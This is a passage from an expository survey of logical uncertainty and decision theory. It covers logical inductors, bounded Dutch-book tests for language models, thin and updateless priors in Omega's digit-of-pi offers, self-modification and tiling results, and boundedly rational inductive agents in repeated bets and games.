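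So for any day and any computable assignment of fractions between 0 and 1 to sentences, some logical inductor has exactly those prices on that day. A logical inductor could therefore be certain that day that 1 + 1 = 3. The deductive process settles the 10^100th digit of π on some finite day, so a logical inductor can price "the digit is 1" at 0.90 every day until then, whether or not the digit is 1. An agent with this credence would prefer the bet to the guaranteed 0.6 until the digit was settled.

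The result about pseudorandom digits does not help with this bet, because it guarantees only that the price of the nth claim in an infinite sequence is close to 1/2 on day n for every n beyond some N. It puts no limit on N. No limit could hold for all logical inductors, because changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days still leaves a logical inductor.

Even for one particular algorithm, there is no general computable rate at which the prices of individual sentences converge. If a program could calculate, for any sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of its limit, we could run the market until that day and read off the limit to within that margin. The limits would then be a computable function that is coherent relative to PA, and no such function exists. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds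 for efficiently written sequences of claims are poor.

We could answer the static question with the definite price that the algorithm produces for every sentence each day, but that price depends on the order of the traders on the list, their weights, and the order in which the search tries prices. In the example with A and not-A, the prices 0.50 and 0.50 are a fixed point, and so are 0.90 and 0.10. If no other trader is active, the search order determines which pair the algorithm finds. The criterion gives no reason to prefer one order to another, much as Eisenstat's theory gives little guidance on the distribution μ. The numbering of the days is also arbitrary, since nothing in the criterion ties day n to the amount of thinking an actual agent has done.

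### Bounded Dutch books at a single moment

We can test credences at one moment by limiting how many claims a trader can combine in a bet, instead of limiting the trader's computing time. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) does this for language models. Its traders can combine at most k logically related claims, and a model's score is the largest profit they can guarantee per unit staked. If the model gives both A and not-A a credence of 0.40, a trader can buy half a share of each for a total of 0.40 and collect 0.50 whichever is true, so the score is 0.10. For any fixed k, a program can check all such bets in polynomial time, whereas checking full coherence is NP-hard.

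Dragonevskiy also trains models by penalising them for these profits. In an experiment with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, he combined this penalty with a second one for inaccurate credences in claims whose truth was known. On new material, the median score on bets involving a claim and its negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 for models trained only to answer factual questions. The answers were no less accurate. The second penalty alone lowered the score to 0.118, so not all of the improvement came from the trader. The paper is a preprint without external peer review.

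An earlier experiment left out the second penalty, and half of its training runs failed. Some of the resulting models gave every claim a credence of about 0.5, and others gave extreme credences that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. Bets on a claim and its negation cannot guarantee much of a loss for either kind of model. Even an immediate test for Dutch books therefore cannot determine whether a credence should be 0.5 or 0.9, and these experiments had to use the known answers to settle that.

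## Thin priors: fixed beliefs that can still learn from computation

A logical inductor has no fixed prior, and its prices keep changing as its traders compute. An agent that uses one to make choices may foresee that more thinking will lead it to act in a way it now disapproves of. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen asks for a "thin" prior that would prevent this. Such a prior would be a fixed set of beliefs about logic that an agent can compute and use to decide in advance how to respond to the results of its later computations. If one existed, it would also give a static account of choice, because it would determine the right act in every situation, including a single bet on a remote digit of π.

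### A coin made from a digit of π

*Naturalistic Logical Updates* presents a case where more computation changes the agent's choice. Omega, a nearly infallible predictor, tells an agent that it has computed the millionth binary digit of π. Before it knew the digit, Omega had committed itself to a rule:

- If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars.
- If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid the 100 dollars had the digit been 0.

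The digit turns out to be 0, and Omega asks for the money.

If the agent considers the offer before computing the digit, when it has credence 1/2 in each value, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is the better policy whenever the agent's credence that the digit is 1 exceeds 100/10,100, or about 1%. But once the agent has computed the digit and found that it is 0, it can no longer win anything, and paying is worth −100 dollars.

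An agent that acts on its latest beliefs therefore refuses to pay. Omega can predict this, so the agent would have received nothing even if the digit had been 1. Before it computes the digit, the agent expects to lose 4,950 dollars by learning it, and would rather stay ignorant or bind itself to pay. In an ordinary bet, calculating the digit never lowers the agent's expected winnings if the calculation is free. It can here because Omega responds to what the agent would do with the result.

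*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012) makes the conclusion harder to avoid. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face Omega's offer, and the AI gets whatever the program wins. The AI cannot compute the digit, but the program will have time to. Only whether the program pays matters, so the AI is in effect deciding whether to accept a bet that wins 10,000 dollars if the digit comes out one way and loses 100 if it comes out the other. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of π at all should accept. It therefore writes a program that pays even when the program has a proof that the digit went against it. If the AI would refuse in the program's place, it has a reason to replace itself. Slepnev finds this startling, because the program has to keep giving weight to a world that it has proved to be as impossible as one where 2 + 2 = 5.

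A commenter on Slepnev's post objects that the offer may not make sense. If the digit is 1, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit is 0, and no correct verification has that result. Another commenter proposes that Omega look for the shortest proof that "if the digit is 0, the agent pays" and the shortest proof that "if the digit is 0, the agent refuses", and accept the conclusion of the shorter one. This gives the intended answer as long as the agent's behaviour is easier to prove than the digit's value, but it could fail for a digit whose value has a very short proof.

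*Naturalistic Logical Updates* reports an argument by Garrabrant that gives the question a more concrete meaning. Omega can find out what the agent would do by simulating it and feeding the simulation a false result. An agent that seems to have computed a 0 cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, paying earns the real agent $10,000. Garrabrant concludes that the agent should follow the policy it would have endorsed beforehand, without calculating the probability that it is simulated.

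Another comment on Slepnev's post gives a reason to doubt that a digit is like a coin. An agent that sees how a coin landed learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds, and the value of a policy across the whole collection stays the same. But an agent that computes a digit learns something about the collection itself, so the value of the policy changes. The commenter tentatively concludes that the agent should not pay. That may be the right advice for an agent that already knows the digit, but an AI that doesn't know it would still write a program that pays.

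### How updating changes what an agent cares about

Benson-Tilsen's argument for a thin prior generalises from such cases:

1. Start with an ordinary coin in place of the digit. Before the toss, the agent wants its later self to pay if Omega asks. The later self has seen the coin land the wrong way, so it refuses if it acts on updated beliefs. The earlier self therefore has a reason to bind the later one.
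2. The two selves behave like agents with different goals. The earlier self gives weight to both outcomes and accepts a loss in one for a gain in the other. The later self gives no weight to the outcome in which it would have won. Benson-Tilsen calls these weights a "caring measure".
3. One might reply that only the agent's beliefs have changed, not its values. But its observations always fit many possible worlds, and it has to trade off what happens in one against what happens in another. Giving one world twice the weight has the same effect on these trade-offs whether we describe it as a higher probability or as higher stakes. So there is no obvious way to separate the two and say that the values stayed fixed.
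4. For empirical facts, a fixed prior removes the conflict. The agent uses it to choose a whole policy, which can prescribe different acts after different observations. Both selves then evaluate policies with the same weights, so the later one pays and the earlier one has no reason to bind it.
5. The results of computations create the same conflict. An agent that cannot yet compute a digit has to give weight both to worlds where it is 0 and to worlds where it is 1, although one of these is impossible. When it computes the digit, it withdraws the weight from the impossible worlds.
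6. The agent therefore needs a fixed prior over logical facts as well, but nobody knows how to construct a suitable one.

A commenter on the post finds it paradoxical that what an agent cares about changes as it learns mathematics, and wonders whether maximising expected utility is therefore wrong.

An agent that chooses policies by a fixed prior can still learn. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, points out that the agent can decide to make a later act depend on later information, if its prior favours doing so. If nobody is predicting the agent and it loses nothing by computing a digit, the best policy for an ordinary bet is to compute the digit and then choose.

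Step 6 is difficult because an agent has to do some logic to use a prior over logic. It can calculate an empirical prior without observing the world, but calculating a logical prior more accurately may reveal facts that the prior is supposed to leave open. Demski's 2012 prior has this defect, because a longer search for contradictions eventually settles any digit. An agent using this prior would switch from paying Omega to refusing just because it had computed the prior more precisely.

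### What a thin prior has to do

Benson-Tilsen first requires the prior to be updateless. Computing it more precisely, without explicitly conditioning on anything, must not make it penalise worlds for violating further logical facts. Facts that the prior includes from the start are harmless. If it already includes the millionth digit of π, the agent intends to refuse Omega at every stage, so its earlier and later selves agree.

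A computable prior that is coherent only in propositional logic comes close to meeting this requirement, because theorems of PA affect it only when the agent conditions on them. But an agent with limited time would still discover long tautologies while calculating the prior. Benson-Tilsen allows for a weaker requirement, under which the prior need only be updateless enough to make the resulting agent stable.

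The prior must also reflect the consequences of policies. In Omega's case, it must reflect that the agent's policy affects what Omega does when the digit is 1. Suppose it instead assigns a 50% chance to Omega handing over the 10,000 dollars in that case, whatever the agent's policy. Paying then appears to be worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 2,450 dollars and refusing 2,500 dollars, so the agent refuses.

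What Omega's program does when it examines the agent's program is itself a logical fact, so the prior has to include some facts about programs while leaving out the digit. It is hard to say in general which facts to include. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* sets this difficulty aside and assumes we already have a formal system we trust to prove what an agent would have gained from another strategy. It then uses that system to build a substitute for updatelessness.

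Finally, the agent must be able to learn from computations, however long they take, because the world is too complicated to plan for using only the agent's initial knowledge. Conditioning an ordinary propositional prior on proofs allows some learning but leaves the agent open to trolling. Eisenstat's prior avoids the endless swings in belief that trolling causes, and it seems to do well on the first requirement. It does much less well on the third, because the agent learns no patterns in the source of the theorems. The prior's random speaker also gives the agent no knowledge of what its policies would lead to.

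### Thin and small priors

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a thin prior from a "small" one, an idea he tentatively credits to Paul Christiano. A small prior is a finite belief state that the agent computes once. The agent uses it to decide which computations to run next, those computations determine what it does after that, and so on. For example, an agent could run a logical inductor for ten days, find the program that the prices on day 10 rank highest, and permanently hand control to that program.

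Such an agent is probably stable, but only because it never reconsiders its first decision. We can say only that it will later do whatever seemed best when it made that decision. We should be able to say more about an agent with a thin prior, since it would keep using the prior as its beliefs and we could examine those beliefs at any time. Benson-Tilsen would nevertheless accept a small prior if it contained enough for the agent to learn from later computations and we understood it well enough to rely on the resulting agent.

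### The mathematical form of the prior

The simplest candidate is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, where each sequence assigns a truth value to every sentence. Δ(2^ω) denotes the set of such distributions. One can restrict the sequences to those that respect propositional logic. To make the prior usable, one can also require that a program calculate the probability of any finite list o of computational results in a reasonable time for its length.

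A more general candidate has a separate distribution P[o] for each list o, written Obs → Δ(2^ω). The number P[o](φ) is the agent's best guess about whether φ would be true if the computations came out as o says. These distributions all come from a single prior by conditioning if, for every new result ψ,

P[o and ψ](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ).

Benson-Tilsen allows systems that violate this equation, as causal suppositions do. Someone who sees a low reading on a barometer should expect a storm, but someone who supposes that a child has pushed the needle down should not. Conditioning on a low reading leads one to expect a storm even when one wants to suppose that the needle was pushed. An agent that supposes a computation had a different result may similarly want to hold other facts fixed, such as how Omega's program works. In a third form, Act → Δ(2^ω), the prior gives, for each possible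 action, the agent's beliefs about what would be true if it took that action.

Ordinary probability theory uses the available information without adding any by choosing the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most evenly spread one that fits the information. For a die known only to have six faces, this gives each face a probability of 1/6. Benson-Tilsen would like a logical counterpart that includes the results computed so far and adds no further logical information. Giving every basic sentence an independent probability of 1/2 would add no information, but the prior would then contain no information about the consequences of policies. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* likewise warns that assigning probability 1/2 to everything provides too little structure to produce reasonable choices.

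### Why a logical inductor is not thin

A logical inductor learns from computation, so it may seem a natural candidate for a thin prior. Benson-Tilsen considers a version whose prices do not explicitly refer to logic. To get this market's credences about π, one conditions its prices on an initial part of PA long enough to define π and the number 10^100. On day 10, its conditional credence that the 10^100th binary digit is 0 is at best around 1/2, because nobody has had time to compute the digit. By about day 10^100, it is close to 0 or 1, depending on the digit.

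The agent has conditioned on the same axioms both times, so under a fixed prior the two credences would be equal. They differ because some traders have computed the digit and their bets have moved the price. The agent's credence has changed in response to a logical fact that the agent never explicitly conditioned on.

This also makes the update hard to undo. Once a computation has finished and returned 0, the market's current prices provide no reasonable estimate of what the prices would have been if the result had been 1. An agent facing Omega needs that kind of estimate because its policy has to cover the case in which the digit was different.

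A comment on Benson-Tilsen's post raises another problem with leaving the learning to traders. Some traders may be programs that trade to influence the agent's behaviour, even at a loss. For example, a trader might keep selling shares in "the bridge is safe" too cheaply because a low price stops the agent from crossing. Such a trader eventually runs out of money, so the market's long-run guarantees still hold. But at any finite time it may be distorting the prices, even if the market has had more than enough time to learn all the logical facts that we know. The commenter would rather study this as a problem about belief than about decisions, but it seems to matter for both, since an agent that chooses by these prices gives traders a reason to manipulate them.

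### Choosing a policy with an early market

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses an early stage of a logical inductor in place of a thin prior. An agent with time to run the inductor for n days first runs it to a much earlier day, f(n), and uses the prices on that day to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the day-n prices as input and outputs an act. It can be as simple as "take the act with the highest expected utility at the day-n prices", so the agent can still benefit from the later computation.

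In the long run, this agent pays Omega as long as the digit is too hard for the market to compute by day f(n). The method also helps against a predictor with less computing power than the agent. Suppose the predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave behind a smaller prize next to it. The agent can run the predictor's calculation, so it knows what is in the box before it chooses. Taking both prizes then looks better whatever the box contains. The predictor expects this and leaves the box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy early, using a calculation that the predictor can follow, it can see that a policy of taking only the box will lead the predictor to fill it.

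The post calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how early the agent should choose. If day f(n) is too late, the market has already computed the digit and the agent refuses. If it is too early, the prices can be almost anything. For example, at a price of 0.005 for "the digit is 1", paying is worth 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −49.50 dollars, so the agent refuses for no good reason.

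Someone in the discussion suggests adding stages, with an even earlier market deciding how to use the market on day f(n). Someone replies that this gives more protection against unwanted knowledge but leaves the first decision to a sillier market. They argue that the problem has no general solution, because an agent can identify the information it should ignore only if it has already thought about it at length, and so updated on it, or if it started with a lucky prior.

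The resulting agent is also much like one that uses a small prior. Its chosen policy may include considering other policies later, but this isn't guaranteed. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* acknowledges that the approach would be more convincing if the agent could keep thinking about which policy to use while staying consistent.

### Updating on computations but not on observations

A more modest approach keeps a fixed prior for observations but lets the agent update on what it computes. This agent pays when Omega tosses an ordinary coin, but refuses when Omega uses a digit instead and the agent has computed that it lost. It gives up an expected 4,950 dollars in the second case, but it doesn't need a thin prior or have to give weight to arithmetic it knows is false.

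The sacrifice is small if nobody makes such offers. Omega's exact offer is probably rare, but bargaining could create similar situations, because one party may gain by committing itself before it works out what the other will do. An agent that sees such a case coming could bind itself, or build another agent that will pay, before it does the calculation. But it has to decide which calculations to postpone before it has thought much about anything, so it may make bad commitments.

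Computations are also hard to separate from observations. Suppose the agent reads the digit off a calculator's screen. If this counts as an observation, the agent ignores the reading when it evaluates policies, and pays. If it then checks the result by its own calculation, it refuses to pay. The agent therefore judges that it is better off not checking, so it again prefers ignorance.

### *Understanding Trust*

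Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, examine when an updateless agent would want to change itself. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to alter them. Their simplest agent chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility under its prior p:

π* = the π that maximises E_p(utility, given that the agent's policy is π).

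They prove that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, as long as its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For every self-modifying policy, another policy behaves the same way without the modification and does equally well. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent settles all its future acts in one huge calculation, so it never has to trust a choice that it hasn't already worked out.

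They therefore prove a similar theorem for an agent that still chooses by its prior, but one act at a time. It knows which rule its later selves will follow but not which acts the rule will produce. This theorem needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one other choice, and the agent must expect its separate choices to fit together. It also must not underestimate the value of its best future act, even before it knows which act that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

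Both theorems take the prior as given. For agents with limited computation, Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, whose early beliefs would have to serve as the prior. They admit that these beliefs are "terrible", but hope to reduce the damage by having the agent act as if it had updated whenever that is advantageous.

They illustrate this with a version of Omega's offer that uses a biased coin, where every bias is equally likely at first. Heads costs the agent 10 dollars if it pays, and tails can earn it 100. Before the decisive toss, Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. Suppose there are 20 and all of them land heads, so the probability of another head is 21/22. What the agent should do depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

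- Omega may ask only what the agent would do after seeing these 20 heads. Paying is then worth 100 × 1/22 − 10 × 21/22 = −5 dollars, and the agent should refuse.
- Omega may instead set the chance of a reward by averaging over everything the agent might have seen. Paying after 20 heads then also raises the chance of a reward in all the other cases. The agent should pay regardless of the practice tosses.

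A fixed prior thus recommends using the evidence when Omega's prediction uses it too. To generalise this, Demski and colleagues divide expected utility according to the possible observations o:

E_p(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E_p(u | φ, o), summed over all o.

Let φ be the statement that the agent takes a certain act after one particular observation. If φ has a negligible effect on the probabilities of the observations, and on expected utility after any other observation, the agent can compare acts using only the expected-utility term for the observation in φ. It then behaves as if it had updated on that observation. But the agent uses the same prior to judge whether its act affects the other terms, so a bad enough prior could still mislead it.

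Applying this to computation requires defining what counts as an observation. Demski and colleagues use the agent's entire belief state, which for a logical inductor is its full list of prices. But the inductor prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that states all those prices is far longer than any of them. In unpublished work, Eisenstat assigns suitable probabilities to these long sentences, starting from an inductor that is coherent in propositional logic. Suppose the price of φ is 0.50 today and can only be 0.80 or 0.30 tomorrow. The agent must assign these two outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, because 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.50. If the price rises to 0.80, the change is an ordinary Bayesian update on tomorrow's price list.

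This makes the traders' hidden learning explicit but does little to improve the agent's initial beliefs. Eisenstat's conditions even allow the agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and so to give any change probability 0. Demski and colleagues propose further conditions, for example that confidence in a claim about all numbers should carry over to each instance, including instances too long for the market to price. They only conjecture that some such set of conditions would give a stable agent. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper as an incremental improvement. The follow-up allows for the possibility that any action might disrupt the agent's own computation.

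### Whether the prior is a matter of judgement

Benson-Tilsen suspects that mathematics may be unable to settle what counts as a good thin prior. Probabilities and utilities are partly subjective, and beliefs about what would have followed from a different computational result may be too. If so, the standard for a good thin prior would depend on human judgement. Slepnev similarly describes a logical prior as expressing its creator's arbitrary "logical degrees of caring".

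The commenter who was worried about traders agrees, but thinks there ought to be a solution if we only require a prior that is not actively bad. This is plausible for Omega's original offer, since an agent should pay under any prior that gives the digit more than about a 1% chance of being 1. The weaker requirement helps less when the stakes are closer. If the reward were 150 dollars instead of 10,000, the threshold would be 100/250 = 0.4, so an agent should pay if its prior credence is 1/2 but not if it is 0.3. The choice between a bet on the 10^100th digit and a guaranteed 0.6 is just as sensitive to the prior, and being updateless does not rule out a prior that gives the digit a 0.9 chance of being 1.

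Demski, in *Coherent Care*, counts the need for a prior as a real disadvantage of updateless theories, because their rivals need only the agent's current beliefs. He thinks one of the main philosophical questions for supporters of these theories is which mathematical truths the prior should include. Stability alone cannot settle this, because an agent whose prior includes the millionth digit refuses to pay Omega, an agent whose prior leaves it open pays, and neither has a reason to change.

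## Learning to choose without logical omniscience

A thin prior would settle what an agent should choose the first time it faces a bet. Oesterheld and colleagues aim for less with their theory of boundedly rational inductive agents (BRIAs), which requires only that an agent do well in the long run over a series of decisions. It is a dynamic account of choice, much as logical induction is a dynamic account of belief. They abandon logical omniscience for two reasons. Some calculations, such as finding a remote digit of π, are too long, and self-reference would be a problem even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

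### Options whose value depends on the choice

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate self-reference with the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A computer program chooses between two options:

- a₀ pays 1/2.
- a₁ pays 1 if the program, run on this very problem, chooses a₀, and pays 0 otherwise.

Suppose the program is deterministic, knows every logical fact, and always takes the option that is worth more. Its choice is a logical fact about its code, so it knows that too. If it chooses a₀, then a₁ is worth 1 and it should have chosen a₁. If it chooses a₁, then a₁ is worth 0 and it should have chosen a₀. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such program exists. Games have a similar structure, because each player's best move depends on what the other will do, and each is reasoning about the other.

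The program should arguably compare what it would get by taking each option and choose a₀, since a program that takes a₁ never gets anything. But the usual way to calculate what it would get is to condition on its taking the option. If the program is already certain that it will take a₀, it gives taking a₁ a probability of 0. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the expected utility of a₁ is then 0/0, which is undefined.

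Proofs can also go wrong here. In what Demski and Garrabrant call the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. It searches for a proof that taking the 5 leads to more money than taking the 10. If it finds one it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to take the 10, but with enough time to search it always takes the 5. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0":

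1. Suppose PA proves S. The agent then finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if PA proves S, then S is true. PA can itself carry out this argument.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves S, and the agent takes the 5.

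The agent rejects the 10 because of a claim that is true only because it rejects the 10, and further thought does not correct the mistake.

### Beliefs that the agent never tests

Giving up logical omniscience does not solve this problem. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that repeatedly uses a logical inductor's conditional expectations to choose between the 5 and the 10. In his example, one trader in the inductor starts with most of the money and bets that the 10 would be worth almost nothing if the agent took it. The agent therefore takes the 5, which cancels the bet. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet in every later round, so the agent may take the 5 forever.

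In a comment on the post, Eisenstat says this particular example can be fixed by making the inductor respect propositional logic and give proved statements a price of 1. But he wants a method for decisions where the agent cannot prove what its options lead to.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means forcing the agent to take every option some small share of the time. The agent then learns that the 10 is better. However, Garrabrant notes that even rare exploration could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. It can also teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the agent's utility in round n is

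(amount taken + 100 × Pₙ(the agent takes the 5)) / 1,000,

where Pₙ is the agent's own credence in that round. An agent that reliably takes the 5 gets about 0.105 per round, and one that reliably takes the 10 gets about 0.010. But within any single round Pₙ is already fixed, so whenever the agent explores, it finds that the 10 pays 0.005 more. It learns to take the 10 and misses most of the available reward.

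### Estimates, promises and tests

In each round t of Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, the agent faces a finite set of options. It takes one, states an estimate e_t of the reward it will get, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for the other options, so it avoids the question of what they would have yielded.

The agent considers a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis h recommends an option and promises a reward h_t. A BRIA must meet two conditions.

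The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. In other words, as T grows, any positive value of the average

(1/T) × Σ (e_t − r_t), summed over rounds 1 to T,

must shrink to zero. The average may stay negative.

The other condition is coverage. The agent rejects h in a round if h promises more than the agent's own estimate. It may do this infinitely often only if it has tested h and found that h breaks its promises. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option that h recommends, and the record of h after T rounds is

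R_T(h) = Σ (r_t − h_t), summed over the test rounds up to T.

The agent covers h if it rejects h only finitely often, or if the record of h falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that without promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has the highest average reward can favour a worse one. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives the number it picks. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. A second, worse hypothesis recommends the smallest number above 1/2, or the largest if none is above 1/2. If the agent tests the first only when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second only when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. Promises correct for this because the first hypothesis promises 0.9 when 0.9 is available and always keeps its promises, so the agent cannot keep rejecting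 it.

### Repeated bets on digits of π

In the repeated version of the bet on π, the agent can take the 2^t-th binary digit of π in round t, or a guaranteed amount x_t that changes from round to round. Assume that nobody with the agent's computing power can predict these digits better than chance. Oesterheld and colleagues derive the agent's long-run behaviour as follows:

1. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed amount and promises exactly x_t. It never breaks a promise, so its record is always 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is at least x_t.
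2. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, say 0.45. After 1,000 tests it has promised 450 and earned about 500, so its record is about +50 and rising. The agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often too. The same is true of promises of 0.49, 0.499 and so on, so in the limit the agent's estimate is at least 1/2.
3. The agent therefore estimates at least the larger of 1/2 and x_t. Since it must not overestimate on average, it also has to earn that much on average.
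4. If it cannot predict the digits, it can earn that much only by taking the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the guaranteed amount when x_t is above 1/2, in a share of rounds that tends to 1.

Suppose the guaranteed amount x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. Always taking it earns 0.45 on average, and always taking the digit earns about 0.50. A BRIA learns to earn about 0.55 by taking the digit when x_t is 0.3 and the guaranteed amount when x_t is 0.6. It thus learns to value an unpredictable digit at 1/2, though neither condition involves probability. If the guaranteed amount is always 0.6, the agent learns to take it almost every time.

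Step 2 requires the timing of the tests to be unrelated to the digits. If the agent tested the hypothesis only when the digit was 0, the hypothesis's record would fall and the agent could keep rejecting it. The assumption that the digits are unpredictable rules this out.

### Repeated adversarial offers

The same method removes the contradiction in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One hypothesis always recommends a₀ and promises a reward of 1/2. That promise always holds, so from some round on the agent's estimate is at least 1/2, and the agent's average reward must approach at least 1/2. Since taking a₁ always gives a reward of 0, the share of rounds in which the agent takes a₁ must tend to zero.

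If a hypothesis that promises a reward of 1 for taking a₁ keeps outpromising the agent, the agent has to keep testing it. Each test yields 0 and lowers the hypothesis's record by 1. The agent never has to decide what a₁ would have yielded in the rounds when it took a₀, the question that caused the contradiction.

Much of the literature on learning to choose judges an agent by its regret, which is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by following the best of some set of strategies. The usual requirement is that average regret fall to zero. No deterministic agent can achieve this in this problem. If it takes a₀ in a share q of the rounds, it earns q/2 on average, while always taking a₀ would have earned 1/2 and always taking a₁ would seemingly have earned q. Its average regret is therefore at least 1/4 whatever q is. An agent can reduce its average regret to zero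 by tossing a coin that the other side cannot predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues would rather not make rationality depend on having such a coin.

They also give an example in which minimising regret leads to a lower reward. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. That option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the other is worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes the other earns 1/4 and has no regret. A deterministic BRIA can learn to earn 3/4, because a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 3/4 is right whenever the agent follows it.

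Bell, Linsefors and colleagues find a similar limit for value-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns an estimated value for each action. Such an agent can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one in which every action the agent might take is best given that policy. Always taking the first option is not ratifiable, because the other option would then yield 1/4 more.

### An auction between hypotheses

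Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA exists for any class of hypotheses that a program can list and compute. They construct one by auctioning off each decision:

1. Each hypothesis has an account in a virtual currency, which starts at zero. In round t, the ith hypothesis on the list receives an allowance, for example 1/(t × i²).
2. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller.
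3. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent gets.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money each time it wins, until it can no longer afford high bids. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, because hypotheses can lose only money they have received. The allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so average overestimation does too. But the total allowance each hypothesis receives grows without limit. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, that hypothesis must have lost all its money in tests, so its record falls without limit.

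The auction needs little computation beyond running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes on the order of t² steps in round t, the agent needs only slightly more, for example t² × log log t. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld contrasts the auction, which only has to find the highest bid, with the algorithm for logical induction, which has to search for a list of prices that balances all the trades.

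The agent needs somewhat more computing time than its hypotheses. If it were as fast as them, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. If the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 in infinitely many rounds, this hypothesis would outpromise it infinitely often. The agent would never test the hypothesis in those rounds and so would not be a BRIA.

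### Guaranteed and random rewards

The argument about the guaranteed amount x_t applies more widely. Suppose that in every round an efficient method can identify an option and a reward that the agent is sure to get if it takes that option. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a BRIA's average reward will be at least the average of these guaranteed rewards. So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA if it can always identify an option that lets it keep what it has.

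When someone predicts the agent's choices, the theorem's guarantee depends on how good the predictions are. In a version of Garrabrant's example where the predictor foresees every choice, taking the 5 always gives a reward of 0.105, and a BRIA learns to earn at least that. But if the predictor knows only the agent's usual habits, an agent that usually takes the 10 gets about 0.005 from an isolated test of the 5. The theorem then guarantees much less, although the agent would be better off if it reliably took the 5.

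A similar theorem applies to options with random payoffs. If an efficient method can identify such an option and calculate its expected payoff in each round, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average. The theorem also covers payoffs that only look random, as long as no method within the relevant computing limits can select infinitely many rounds in which the average payoff differs from the calculated one.

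### Games between learning agents

Two BRIAs can also play a game against each other. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2/3 if they cooperate and 1/3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 1/3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each BRIA's average reward will be at least this much in the limit. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, there are two BRIAs whose long-run play comes as close to it as one likes. So two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time.

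Game theorists have long known similar "folk theorems" for repeated games, in which players cooperate because they fear later punishment. BRIAs care only about the current round, so they must cooperate for a different reason. In the proof, both agents estimate a reward of, say, 0.5 in every round. In 97% of rounds they cooperate without testing any hypotheses. In the remaining rounds, chosen at random, one agent tests an action while the other gives the response that is worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 0.6 is therefore tested only when the opponent also defects. Each test yields only 1/3, so the hypothesis's record falls.

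Defecting would have yielded 1 in the other 97% of rounds, but the agent never tests defection in those rounds. The hypothesis cannot adjust its promises because it cannot predict which rounds will be tests. Coverage therefore seems to allow considerable bias in when the agent tests its hypotheses. The bias happens to support cooperation here, but the theorem also allows outcomes in which one player gets barely more than it can guarantee itself.

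The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent playing against an exact copy of itself would learn to cooperate, because whenever it tries to defect, the copy does too. If the agents differ, a hypothesis may get its agent to defect when the other does not, for instance by basing its recommendation on one pixel of an image. Versions of the theory with different assumptions lead to Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own move, and in the prisoner's dilemma this means that both defect. Agents in Oesterheld's own experiments generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were simple and did not try to coordinate with the other agent's.

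### Judging each decision separately

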